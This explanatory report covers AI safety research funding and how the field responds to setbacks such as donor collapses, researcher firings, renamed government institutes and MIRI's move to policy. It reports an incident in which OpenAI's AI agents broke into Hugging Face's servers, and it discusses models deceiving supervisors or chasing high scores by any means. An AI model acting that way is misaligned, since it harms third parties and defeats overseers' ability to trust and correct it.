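# How AI safety research funding and priorities hold up after high-profile setbacks

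## Who pays for AI safety research and what counts as a setback

AI safety research is meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. It includes technical work on the systems, tests of what they can do, computer security, and studies of how companies and governments should control their use. Alignment research is the part that tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend.

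A standard example of alignment research is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is meant to change how a language model behaves in ordinary use. Human raters compare pairs of the model's answers. Researchers train a second model to predict which answer the raters would prefer, then train the language model to give answers that the second model scores highly.

Other safety research is more like accident investigation. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in outside organisations METR and Redwood Research to work out what had happened. Redwood's chief scientist and two METR researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises, according to the technology news site TNW. Their work gave outsiders an account of the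 break-in that didn't come from OpenAI alone. It wasn't alignment research, because it didn't change the agents' aims.

### Philanthropists, companies and governments

Money for AI safety research comes through three channels, which differ a good deal in who makes the funding decisions and how quickly the money can stop.

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is by far the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety research. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training and recruiting people for the field), with 2026 on course to pass $1 billion. A commitment is money promised to a grantee, which the funder may pay over several years. Professional grantmakers make the decisions, and a typical grant now needs active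 approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. In one case, Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for a new institute 12 days after the first conversation.

Other funders rely on part-time advisers. Manifund, a donation platform, reports in its running digest, the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), that twelve part-time recommenders at the Survival and Flourishing Fund advised two donors in 2026: Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune also supplies most of Coefficient's money. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a hiring appeal for Coefficient's AI teams, describes most of the available capital as waiting on a tiny number of advisers. A recruiter has reason to say that, but Manifund's figures support the claim. It estimates that one fund moved about $15 million in 2025 with roughly one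 person's full-time work.

A philanthropist can withdraw funding at any time before paying it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund published its recommendations on 30 September 2026 and withdrew one of them three days later because of public statements by the researcher concerned, who had already received an earlier, smaller grant. The Navigation Fund, another foundation, once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but Manifund found no evidence that it ever provided the money. Recipients can usually keep money already paid, except when a donor goes bankrupt and the estate makes a legal demand, called a clawback, for the return of money they received before the collapse.

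Frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general models, pay for their own safety teams out of revenue and investment. They can also offer access to unreleased models and very large amounts of computing power, which most philanthropists can't. The dollar value of this support is hard to estimate. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, last updated in January 2025, put it at $32 million a year for four companies, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. It guessed the size of each safety team, multiplied by the median salary, and doubled the result to cover overheads. The figure is best read as a low estimate for an earlier period, because it assumes Anthropic has 164 employees in total, which is badly out of date, and bases the doubling on the accounts of nonprofits that use far less computing power.

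Companies also support outside researchers. OpenAI gave $7.5 million to a research fund run by the British government. In *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab, a smaller AI company, offers up to $50,000 in credits for its training service.

Inside a company, executives can end a safety researcher's work in a single meeting. In October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, including Tomek Korbak, its main technical contact with METR. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) reproduces Korbak's account, in which the head of safety said the company no longer trusted him, and a guard took his badge and walked him out. Korbak believes he was fired for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026)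 reports OpenAI's position that the three broke clear policies on sensitive information and that the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. Either way, all three immediately lost their access to OpenAI's models.

Legislators set the budgets for government funding, and ministers and agency heads decide how to spend the money. Britain's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a fund for outside researchers. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* puts the fund at more than £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and reports first grants to 60 projects in eight countries. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* puts a typical grant at £50,000 to £1 million and reports OpenAI's statement that it has no influence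 over which projects are funded.

The American counterpart, a much smaller unit of the Commerce Department that tests advanced models, is now named the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. Congress has moved more slowly than the executive branch in changing the centre. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee advanced a bill in June 2026 that would establish the centre in law. In 2026 the centre also lost two directors, stopped publishing its research and, according to two unnamed former officials, had its officials asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politics will influence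 the findings, while others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* summarises a report in which a White House official gave coordination problems with the Commerce Department as the reason for the move.

These funding channels overlap. A government fund holds money from a company, and a research group may draw on several sources. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the nonprofit's backers. A shock in one channel can therefore affect people who thought their money came from another.

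### Effective altruism and longtermist funding

Much of the early philanthropic money came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways to do good. Its members compare causes by how much an extra dollar would achieve, which led some of them to global health and others to AI. The case for AI usually rested on longtermism, the view that effects on humanity's long-run future deserve great weight. In practice, longtermist grants fund work on AI risk, pandemic prevention, and building the community that works on both. In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, explained the early interest in AI as a bet on an improbable outcome that would matter enormously if it happened.

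Several crises have involved this network. The charitable fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX was a longtermist funder, and when OpenAI's board removed its chief executive in 2023, the press dwelt on some directors' ties to effective altruism. Berger told Smith that the effective altruist label has "a lot of baggage at this point", though he still defends the goal behind it. Coefficient still funds a lot of the movement's infrastructure, but many of Coefficient's staff come from outside the movement.

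### Six kinds of setback

A setback is a public event that damages the field's money, people, reputation or methods. Six kinds have turned up so far, or seven if one is fussy about the difference between a donor who fails and a donor who leaves:

- Lost donor: a funder goes bankrupt, closes or walks away, and grantees lose income they had planned on.
- Leadership crisis: the people who run an organisation fall out in public, with each other or with their own safety staff.
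- Withdrawn promise: a company or funder drops an undertaking that others relied on, such as a share of computing power or a yearly sum.
- Failed line of research: a method that took up years of work turns out not to do what researchers hoped.
- Political change: a government renames, shrinks or redirects a public body.
- Harmful AI incident: an AI system does damage outside the laboratory. This can hurt the field's standing and increase demand for its work at the same time.

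Some events belong under two headings. The dated list gives each event the heading that fits it best.

- November 2022: FTX files for bankruptcy and its charitable fund shuts down (lost donor).
- November 2023: OpenAI's board dismisses its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returns within days (leadership crisis).
- May 2024: OpenAI disbands its Superalignment team, less than a year after promising a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to that work (withdrawn promise).
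- February 2025: Britain renames its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (political change).
- March 2025: Google DeepMind researchers report that sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for reading a model's internal states, did worse than simpler methods on a practical test, and they cut back work on them (failed line of research).
- June 2025: the United States drops "safety" from the name of its own institute (political change).
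- April 2026: the American centre's new director loses the job within days of getting it (political change).
- July 2026: OpenAI discloses its agents' break-in at Hugging Face (harmful AI incident).
- July 2026: the next director, Chris Fall, resigns after three months, as reported by Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (political change).
- August 2026: EA Funds closes the Long-Term Future Fund, a source of small grants since 2017, and opens a successor (lost donor).
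- October 2026: OpenAI confirms the firing of three safety researchers (leadership crisis).
- November 2026: the Associated Press reports that the American centre's officials have been answering informally to the White House (political change).

These events differ greatly in size. The Long-Term Future Fund was giving $5 million to $6 million a year up to 2024, and Manifund records only $1.2 million in 2025, when Coefficient more than doubled its commitments. The closure has little effect on the field as a whole, but it could matter more than any other event on the list to someone who needed $25,000 to spend half a year on an independent project.

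### What it means to hold up

Whether the field holds up after an event like these depends on what one counts, and four measures are worth keeping apart.

Money is the easiest thing to count but also the easiest to overstate, because reports use "funding" to mean forecasts, commitments and payments alike. Manifund cites a September 2026 report that the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, had announced $815 million in commitments across all its programmes and paid out nearly $200 million. Forecasts are even less certain. Smith quotes one estimate that stock-market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Anthropic has since listed, but in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks what would happen to safety funding if the leading companies lost 80% of their value, given how much of the donors'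 wealth may depend on AI.

The second measure is staffing, which covers how many people work in the field, how many stay, and whether organisations can keep experienced leaders. Staff can leave after a crisis even when funding holds. Berger told Smith that government AI institutes have struggled to retain staff.

Total spending on AI safety research could grow while becoming concentrated in a few fashionable methods, leaving the field badly placed if those methods failed. OpenAI made a version of this argument for its gift to the Alignment Project, saying it wanted to support work that would still matter if today's dominant methods stopped scaling.

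The last measure is whether safety staff have the computing power and authority to affect decisions. This includes whether they can test the newest model before its release and whether a bad result leads to any delay. Outsiders find this measure the hardest to observe because it rarely appears in budgets or grants databases.

A safety team's budget can grow while its authority shrinks, as an invented example shows. Suppose a company, after a public row over safety, doubles its safety budget from $40 million to $80 million over three years and enlarges the team from 40 people to 60. At the start, the team has 1,000 of the company's 10,000 chips, or 10%, and the head of safety can stop a release. A full test of the newest model takes 100 chips, so the team can run ten tests at once. Three years later, the team has 2,000 of the company's 100,000 chips, or 2%, and the newest model is so much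 larger that a full test takes 1,000 chips, so the team can run only two at once. The head of safety still writes a memo before each launch but can only advise, not stop the release, and executives have usually set the date by then.

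## Arguments for continuing alignment research after a setback

Within days of FTX's collapse in November 2022, Open Philanthropy announced that it would raise its funding bar (the lowest expected value per dollar at which it makes a grant) but keep funding work on AI risk. People who stay in alignment research after a setback usually give some mix of five arguments: the risk is as large as before, lost time is hard to make up, each additional dollar does more good, trained people are scarce, and the work can be worth doing even if it will probably fail. These arguments vary a lot in strength, and none applies to every kind of setback.

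### The risk is the same size

A donor's fraud or a quarrel between a chief executive and a board does not change the factors that determine whether an AI system trained with human feedback turns out dangerous. *Success without dignity*, a 2023 essay by Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky, discusses several of these factors. They include how often the system can score better by deceiving its supervisors than by doing the task, and whether training tends to produce a system that does what its supervisors meant or one that pursues high scores by any means. Two others are whether supervisors check each step of a long task or only the result, and whether a very capable system has to form ambitious goals of its own.

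A researcher deciding whether to continue after a setback needs to know how much of the risk the work can remove, as well as how large the risk is. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 10%, and a company's safety team can cut it by a tenth, or one percentage point, because executives delay a release when the team's tests go badly. After a leadership crisis, the executives stop listening, and the same tests cut the risk by only a hundredth, or 0.1 percentage points. The risk is still about 10%, but the team's work now removes only a tenth as much of it as before. Someone on that team might reasonably leave for another safety job.

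A setback can also be evidence about the risk. If safety staff lose a public fight inside a company that builds advanced AI, outsiders have some reason to think the danger is greater than they had supposed. Fraud by a major donor is evidence about the judgement of the people who vouched for him, some of whom also vouched for high estimates of AI risk. It is only weak evidence against those estimates, because judging a businessman's honesty and judging a training method are different skills. It should matter a little to someone who took the estimates on trust, and hardly at all to someone who worked through the technical case independently.

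### Lost time is hard to buy back

Coefficient Giving argued in September 2026 that organisations need time to hire, expand and plan, so money they receive now is worth more than money that arrives in two years. It was explaining why it had sped up its grants, which it did partly to prepare the field for a possible wave of new donors. The argument is stronger for a team that has just lost its income. If the team closes for two years, its staff will take other jobs, and somebody will have to recruit again before any research begins. Some research also has to happen in sequence, with each experiment depending on the result of the last, so doubling the budget doesn't halve the time it takes.

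The comparison slightly understates the case for waiting, because donors can invest the money in the meantime. At a 7% return, $10 million grows to about $11.4 million in two years, so giving now is better only if a dollar does at least 14% more good now than it would then. Whether it does depends heavily on when very powerful AI arrives. Coefficient's head of AI grantmaking now expects it sooner than before, but is unsure of the projections and thinks most of the work would be worth doing even if it arrives late.

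Two models of how fast to spend reached different conclusions. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, tentatively concluded that funders together should spend at least 5% of their capital each year on AI risk, and in some cases up to 35%, when the actual rate was at most 3%. In most cases, their best schedule did 5% to 15% better than spending only the interest. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* describes a model in which the best rate never exceeds 5% a year, even if powerful AI is coming soon. The second paper acknowledges that its model isn't correct, though it may still be right in the ways that matter.

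Both models express recommended spending as a share of capital, so the recommended dollar amount falls when a donor fails. Cook and Corlouer published less than three weeks before FTX went bankrupt. If a third of the field's capital disappears, 5% of what remains is a third fewer dollars, so a funder could follow their advice exactly and still cut its grants.

There is also a respectable case for waiting. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* describes the "patient philanthropist", who cares nearly as much about later benefits as about present ones and so invests now to spend more later. The philosopher Toby Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, found considerations on both sides. Researchers working years ahead can't see which problems will matter, so detailed technical work may be more useful closer to the time of the risk. Work that sets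 a field's direction, helps it grow, or has to happen in a long sequence is more valuable early. On Ord's reasoning, a funder short of money should protect training and slow, sequential projects ahead of studies of today's models that will soon be out of date, unless later work needs those studies as a first step.

### The next dollar does more good

When a funder leaves, some good projects lose their money. The remaining donors then have better unfunded projects to choose from, so their next grants can do more good.

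Assuming logarithmic returns makes it possible to estimate how much more good an extra dollar does after funding falls. Under this assumption, each doubling of a field's funding adds the same benefit, whether the total goes from $10 million to $20 million or from $50 million to $100 million. The benefit is B = k log R + c, where R is total spending, k and c are constants, and the logarithm is natural. The value of one more dollar is the slope of that curve, k/R. If total funding falls from $100 million to $75 million, the slope rises by a factor of 100/75, or about 1.33, so the next dollar does a third more good than it did before.

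The argument gives a remaining donor a reason to give, but the field as a whole is still worse off. It has lost about 42% of the benefit it gained when its funding last doubled, from $50 million to $100 million.

The mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt has explained why returns might follow this curve. He considers a field with many separate problems, where about as many would cost $1 million to $10 million to solve as would cost $10 million to $100 million. The hard problems are no more valuable on average than the easy ones. If researchers solve the easy ones first, each batch of results costs ten times as much as the last. As evidence, he cites the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who observed in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries arrived at a steady rate while the resources spent on them grew exponentially. New drug approvals in the United States have followed a similar pattern, although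 there may be other causes.

The formula may not fit AI safety. Cotton-Barratt warns that it breaks down near the start and end of a field, and cites a count of leading contributors in which young fields followed something closer to a square-root curve. With B = k√R, the same fall in funding raises the value of the next dollar by only about 15%. The formula also fails if one discovery matters far more than all the others, as some people think is true of alignment. The value of a dollar then depends mostly on whether it goes to whoever is about to make that discovery.

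A more practical difficulty is that teams need a minimum size. Suppose a field has ten teams, each of which needs $10 million a year for engineers and computing power and produces nothing useful with less. Funding falls from $100 million to $75 million. If funders spread the cut evenly, every team gets $7.5 million and none produces anything useful. If they fully fund seven teams, the remaining $5 million is only half of what an eighth needs. A donor who then adds $1 million achieves nothing alone, while one who adds $5 million makes the eighth team viable for half its full cost. According to the smooth curve, both donors' money would be worth a third more than before the cut. A small donor can avoid this problem by finding out what others will give before donating, or by supporting work that one person can do.

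The argument is also weaker when people are scarcer than money. Coefficient Giving says that staff time is the main limit on scaling its impact, and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. If the field lost a quarter of its money under those conditions, some of the loss would be money that nobody had yet found a way to spend, so the next dollar would gain little value. The argument was stronger in late 2022, when many grantees faced an immediate loss of income. But it still depended on what the departed funder had supported, because projects that other donors had already turned down would not give those donors better options.

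### Trained researchers are hard to replace

One argument for continuing is that alignment researchers are scarce. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, a 2023 essay, counted about seven researchers on OpenAI's scalable alignment team, in a company of about 400. According to the essay, OpenAI wanted to hire more alignment researchers but could find few great ones working on the problem. The field has grown considerably since then, but Coefficient still described a shortage in 2026. If two people leave a team of seven, the team loses more than a quarter of its staff, and the rest have to spend time recruiting.

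Both sources show that good researchers are scarce, but not that they are irreplaceable. Neither measures how long it takes to train a replacement or how many researchers who leave come back. Studies of other sciences have followed researchers after their grants ended, and are a better guide than the impressions of people who are hiring.

The effect of a departure on the field also depends on where the researcher goes. When someone leaves a company's safety team for a nonprofit, the company loses a researcher but the field may gain. Coefficient thinks that many people, especially staff at frontier AI companies, could do more good by starting their own projects, and it launched a programme called Project Tailwind to find and fund them. The field does lose when a researcher leaves safety work altogether because they have no salary for six months. This is a strong argument for short bridging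 grants to individuals, but a much weaker one for keeping a particular organisation open. It doesn't justify continuing with a method that has failed, since the same people could work on something else.

### Low odds can be worth working at

On 1 April 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest alignment organisations, published a post announcing a "death with dignity" strategy. Some readers took it for an April Fools' joke, but he had been saying much the same in earnest for months. In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Jeffrey Ladish summarises Yudkowsky's argument that humanity is very likely doomed, because alignment is extremely hard and nobody has a plausible plan, but that people should still do whatever most raises the log odds of survival.

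Researchers who have despaired of winning can still see that one project helps more than another if they measure progress by the logarithm of the odds of success. Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't, so a 50% chance is odds of 1 to 1. Doubling those odds to 2 to 1 gives a 67% chance, and doubling the odds from a 0.1% chance gives roughly 0.2%. On a logarithmic scale, these two improvements are the same size. Yudkowsky meant this measure partly as an aid to motivation, since 0.1% and 0.2% both round to zero and a move between them can look like no progress.

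Funders should value research by the percentage points it adds to the chance of survival, because the log odds scale is misleading for this purpose. The first of those doublings adds 17 percentage points and the second adds a tenth of a point. Log odds can even rank plans in the wrong order. Suppose one plan has an even chance of leaving humanity's chance of survival at 0.1% or at 1%, and another leaves it at 0.5% for certain. The first plan is better because it gives a 0.55% chance overall, but its average log odds are lower.

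After the correction, there is still a case for work with low odds of success, because the stakes are so large. With about eight billion people alive, lowering the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point would save eight million lives on average. But nobody can measure an effect that small, so it is hard to know whether a project achieves it. A project that does nothing, or does slight harm, looks the same to the people working on it.

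Ladish accepted Yudkowsky's strategy but disliked its name, which made him think of terminally ill patients. He preferred a phrase from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*, in which a losing player "plays to their outs" by working out which cards could still win the game and planning for one of them to turn up. Commenters objected that a card player knows what is in the deck, while nobody knows all the ways that AI development might go well. A person who wrongly believes they have found the only way to succeed may take reckless steps that ruin better options. Ladish conceded this danger but worried more about people who don't try at all. He mentioned a leading alignment researcher whose motivation had suffered from Yudkowsky's constant talk of failure. This is only one anecdote, but it suggests that the field could lose people because of talk of hopeless odds.

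Karnofsky disagreed about the odds. In *Success without dignity* he put the chance of avoiding an AI takeover at more than 10% even if the safety field stopped growing and discovered nothing surprising. Systems of roughly human ability might be easy to align. Companies might test them hard for commercial reasons, such as fear of lawsuits, and the aligned systems could then do much of the remaining safety research. He thought that most successful human efforts, including the eradication of smallpox, look messy up close, and he compared flawed safety measures to a bednet with holes that still stops some mosquitoes. If he is right, doubling the odds from a starting chance of 10% raises that chance by about eight percentage points, and ordinary, imperfect work is worth funding.

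He admitted that many readers would find this picture vague and wishful. Part of it is also out of date. He was reassured that the best models of the time had gone through very little reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its results. He correctly guessed that this would change, and companies now train their leading models with a great deal of it.

If reducing the risk by a tenth of a percentage point is worthwhile, it is just as worthwhile through a treaty or a security rule, so low odds are no reason to prefer alignment research. MIRI itself has since moved most of its effort from technical alignment research to communications and policy, without giving up on the goal.

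### Sunk costs and motivated reasoning

Past spending is no reason to continue, and at their best none of the five arguments relies on it, though critics might suspect that people carry on because they have already given years to the work. But the claim that trained researchers are hard to replace can turn into a sunk-cost argument unnoticed. Suppose a team has spent $8 million on a method and needs $2 million more. The method has a 10% chance of producing a result worth $10 million to funders, so continuing has an expected value of $1 million, less than it would cost, and the team should stop. If the same people could use the $2 million on a different project with a 30% chance of an equally good result, the expected value is $3 million, and funders should keep the team and drop the method. Both calculations leave out the $8 million already spent and count the researchers' skills only for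 what they can achieve from now on.

Motivated reasoning is harder to rule out. Nearly everyone quoted here in favour of continuing has worked in the field or funded it, and would find it painful to conclude that the effort was wasted. Every estimate of the odds also seems to lead to the same advice, which is suspicious. Karnofsky says to continue because the odds are middling and effort matters most when they are, while Yudkowsky says to continue even though the odds are terrible. Both can be right, but readers can fairly ask what either would accept as a reason to stop.

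Yudkowsky and Karnofsky are both suspicious of their own side. Yudkowsky warned against assuming that a favourite plan will work on the grounds that everyone is doomed otherwise. A researcher who makes three such assumptions, each with a 20% chance of being true, is planning for a world with a 0.8% chance of existing. Karnofsky was suspicious, with some reluctance, of people who think that only a brilliant new idea can save humanity. He noted that this belief lets them avoid dealing with regulators and public opinion, which many of them dislike, and do the theoretical work they enjoy.

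An argument can be right even if the person making it has a motive to do so, but that person's confidence is weaker evidence. Claims that outsiders can check should therefore count for more, such as whether good projects are really waiting for money, how long a vacancy takes to fill, and whether a company ever delayed a release because of a safety test.

### Which setbacks each argument covers

| Argument | Setbacks it answers | Where it gives out |
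|---|---|---|
| The risk is the same size | Lost donor, leadership crisis, withdrawn promise, political change | A failed line of research, or an employer that ignores its safety staff |
| Lost time is hard to buy back | Any setback that interrupts sound work | Work that would be better done later, or not at all |
| The next dollar does more good | Lost donor, withdrawn money, cuts to a public body | A crisis that leaves funding intact, or teams below their minimum size |
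| Trained researchers are hard to replace | Any setback that costs people their jobs | Which project they should work on |
| Low odds can be worth working at | Any setback that makes success look less likely | Whether alignment research beats other ways to reduce the risk |

Continuing is hardest to justify when a line of research has failed. The danger is as great as before, but neither that nor a shortage of time or money is a reason to keep using a method that doesn't work. Google DeepMind's researchers stayed in the field after disappointing results with sparse autoencoders. To justify doing the same, a researcher needs another approach with a reasonable chance of working. The arguments for continuing would be much weaker if several unrelated approaches failed for the same underlying reason, because each argument depends on there being something useful left to try.

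A harmful AI incident usually strengthens the first argument in the table because it makes the risk look larger. But it may also show that a company had good safety research and did not use it, in which case more of the same research is unlikely to prevent the next incident.

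## Arguments that commitments fail or that effort should move

In 2024 OpenAI broke up the team that worked on its readiness for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Miles Brundage, its senior adviser on AGI readiness, resigned and wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready". According to The Obsolete Newsletter, his colleagues moved to other teams, and some of their projects were due to go to a new mission alignment team. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that OpenAI later closed that team too and moved its seven employees elsewhere in the company. Because OpenAI reassigned most of the staff, a count of salaries would show almost no loss.

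Critics of voluntary commitments think that safety budgets usually survive a crisis, while safety teams' authority and companies' promises don't. Jan Leike made a similar complaint when he resigned from OpenAI in 2024, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Others think the work should continue but that some setbacks are good reasons to move it elsewhere.

### Resignations as evidence

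The legal scholar Peter Salib (2024) argues in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* that researchers who believed in the danger of AI would leave OpenAI only if it had stopped supporting their work, because the company had the best models to study and plenty of money. He finds it implausible that the two leaders of its Superalignment team were just defending an obsolete department, because both could have moved to equally well-paid jobs making AI more capable. He also isn't reassured by the possibility that the company honestly changed its mind, since it had launched the team less than a year before. He concludes that OpenAI had probably begun to act like a normal company.

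A resignation alone is weak evidence that a commitment failed, because people also leave for other reasons. Brundage wrote that OpenAI's limits on what he could publish had become too much for him, that he wanted more independence, and that he had already given executives much of his advice. He still called the company an exciting place to work. A resignation is better evidence when the person names something specific that the company withheld, as Leike did with computing power.

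A safety researcher who resigns in public loses little influence if the company's leaders will never listen, and may bring regulation closer. But if the leaders might listen, there is an argument for staying, because a public resignation could discourage the careful people the company most needs from working there. Brundage told his colleagues that OpenAI needed employees committed to careful decisions about its models, and he observed elsewhere that companies, rather than regulators, make most of those decisions.

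### Why promises break when they start to cost something

Competition can lead a company to break a sincere safety promise. Suppose a company promises to hold back any model that could carry out a serious cyberattack until it has adequate safeguards. For two years no model comes close, so the promise costs nothing and helps with recruitment. In the third year a model fails the test because it is so capable, which also makes it valuable. The safeguards will take six months to build, and the model would earn $1 billion a month, so keeping the promise would cost the company $6 billion, plus any customers who leave for a rival in the meantime.

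In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, told an interviewer he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined in. Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, agreed but doubted that anyone could enforce such a deal. A month later Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that September, he accused AI companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*.

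Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, turn the problem into a mathematical model. Two firms develop a technology, and each firm's profits rise with its own progress and fall with its rival's. Development can also cause a disaster that destroys both firms, and the risk depends only on how far the leader has gone. With its rival standing still at the same level, a firm prefers to stop once

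d(log π)/dt ≤ λ(t),

where π is its profit, t is its level of technology, and λ is the rate at which disaster arrives. The left side is the proportion by which a little more development would raise profits.

Suppose two rival firms could each do another month of work that would raise all future profits by 3% and carry a 1% chance of disaster. Each would carry on, whatever the other did. If the month instead added 1% to profits and carried a 3% risk, both firms would be better off stopping together. But a firm that stopped alone would still face the 3% risk from its rival's work, and would lose business as well.

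If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, neither continues past the point where the risk equals the gain. Once one firm stops, the other no longer finds another month worth the danger. Competition may still push both further than a monopolist would go. If each firm learns too slowly that the other has stopped, both may race forever, which makes disaster certain.

If each firm suspects strongly enough that its rival is the kind that never stops, the outcome in the model is always disaster. At middling levels of trust, better monitoring can make things worse, because a firm that expects to detect a stop quickly is tempted to wait for its rival to stop first.

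In the model, firms agree on the size of the risk and can never restart after stopping, but real companies disagree about the risk and can end a pause whenever they like. A temporary pause is easier to start than a permanent one, but rivals can't rely on it as much.

People who favour continuing can accept the whole argument and still use it to identify useful work. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models firms that choose how fast to develop AI and see each other's progress only after a delay. Racing is always a possible outcome, but the firms can also keep to a safe pace, because each knows that if it speeds up, its rival will eventually find out and race too. A longer delay weakens this threat by giving a firm that speeds up more time to get ahead. Firms can therefore benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress before they release a model.

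Such disclosures need tests to make them believable, and designing those tests is AI safety research. This is a good answer to the critics, but it supports testing and verification more than alignment research. It also requires companies to give outsiders access, which is another promise that may become hard to keep.

### MIRI's move from alignment to policy

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute changed course because its leaders had lost confidence in the research, not because of a scandal or a shortage of money. From 2013 it had concentrated on agent foundations, the theory of how an ideal reasoner should form beliefs and make decisions. In 2017 it turned to a set of projects that needed more engineering, and in December 2020 Nate Soares, now its president, wrote that this newer effort had "largely failed".

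MIRI (2024) gave two main reasons for putting policy and communications first. It thought the alignment field was very unlikely to make enough progress before somebody built AI smarter than humans, particularly after GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 impressed some of its staff more than they had expected. It had also found the public and politicians more willing to listen. An article by Yudkowsky calling for a worldwide moratorium on large training runs was the most-visited page on *TIME*'s website for a week, and the Democratic leader opened a Senate forum by asking guests for their probability of doom. MIRI still considered policy work very unlikely to succeed, but it knew of no plan with better odds.

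The change ended MIRI's support for its agent foundations team, whose researchers, including Scott Garrabrant, left in June 2024 to work independently. MIRI had considered keeping them as a separate group under its legal umbrella, but its leaders didn't have enough hope in the work (MIRI, 2024). In the comments on the announcement, someone trying to find the researchers a new home reported that an organization set up for several of them had raised only a little money, and that they were mostly applying for funding individually.

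MIRI now campaigns for an international halt to frontier AI development. Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* became a bestseller in 2025, and MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) introduced a daily news service. Its governance researchers study how a halt could work in practice. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a treaty that would stop dangerous advances but let people keep using today's safe applications. MIRI (2025) expected to spend about $8 million in 2026, including $3.2 million on outreach and $2.3 million on research, apparently mostly into governance. It still supports a small amount of alignment work.

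At the end of 2024, MIRI (2024) didn't know whether the donors who had funded alignment research would also fund a campaign. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that MIRI raised $3.4 million against a target of $6 million, then received $2.9 million from an anonymous donor and $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz. The new strategy has attracted money, though about 60% of it came from Moskovitz. Its effect on policy is much less certain. Members of Congress have told MIRI that the book influenced them, but no major government has agreed to a halt.

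Some of the best objections came from people close to MIRI. Lisa Thiergart, a staff member, dissented in a footnote to the 2024 strategy. She thought research was MIRI's greater strength in the long run, and that regulators and company decision-makers needed solid technical evidence more than philosophical arguments aimed at the public. A commenter argued that MIRI had given up too early, since perhaps only 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach to alignment and many of them shared the same assumptions. Physicists had likewise spent decades looking for the ether before Einstein showed that they didn't need it.

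Another commenter argued that a delay is useful only if somebody does alignment research during it, so the goal should be to maximise the length of the delay multiplied by the rate of progress. Suppose alignment needs 20 units of progress, the field makes one unit a year, and dangerous AI is five years away. Doubling the rate of research would produce only ten units in that time, while a 20-year halt would give the field 25 years to produce 25 units. But if the campaign for a halt draws away half the researchers and halves progress, the field makes only 12.5 units in those 25 years, which is too few.

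MIRI's reasoning is sound if alignment can't be solved in the time available. Karnofsky and others think the odds of solving it are much better, and by their estimates an organisation with good alignment researchers should keep them working on it. MIRI's record is a reason for it to stop its own projects, but is weaker evidence against approaches it never tried.

### Safetywashing

Another criticism is that much safety research would happen anyway because it improves companies' products or reputations. Ren, Basart and colleagues tested part of this claim in *Safetywashing* (2024). They use the word to mean presenting a gain in general ability as a gain in safety.

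The researchers took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning. They used principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, to find the weighted combination of scores that best captured the differences between the models. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used it as each model's capability score. They then compared the models' capability ranking with their ranking on each safety benchmark (a standard test for comparing models). A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other.

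| Benchmark or measure | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding of long passages, used in research on supervising very capable AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
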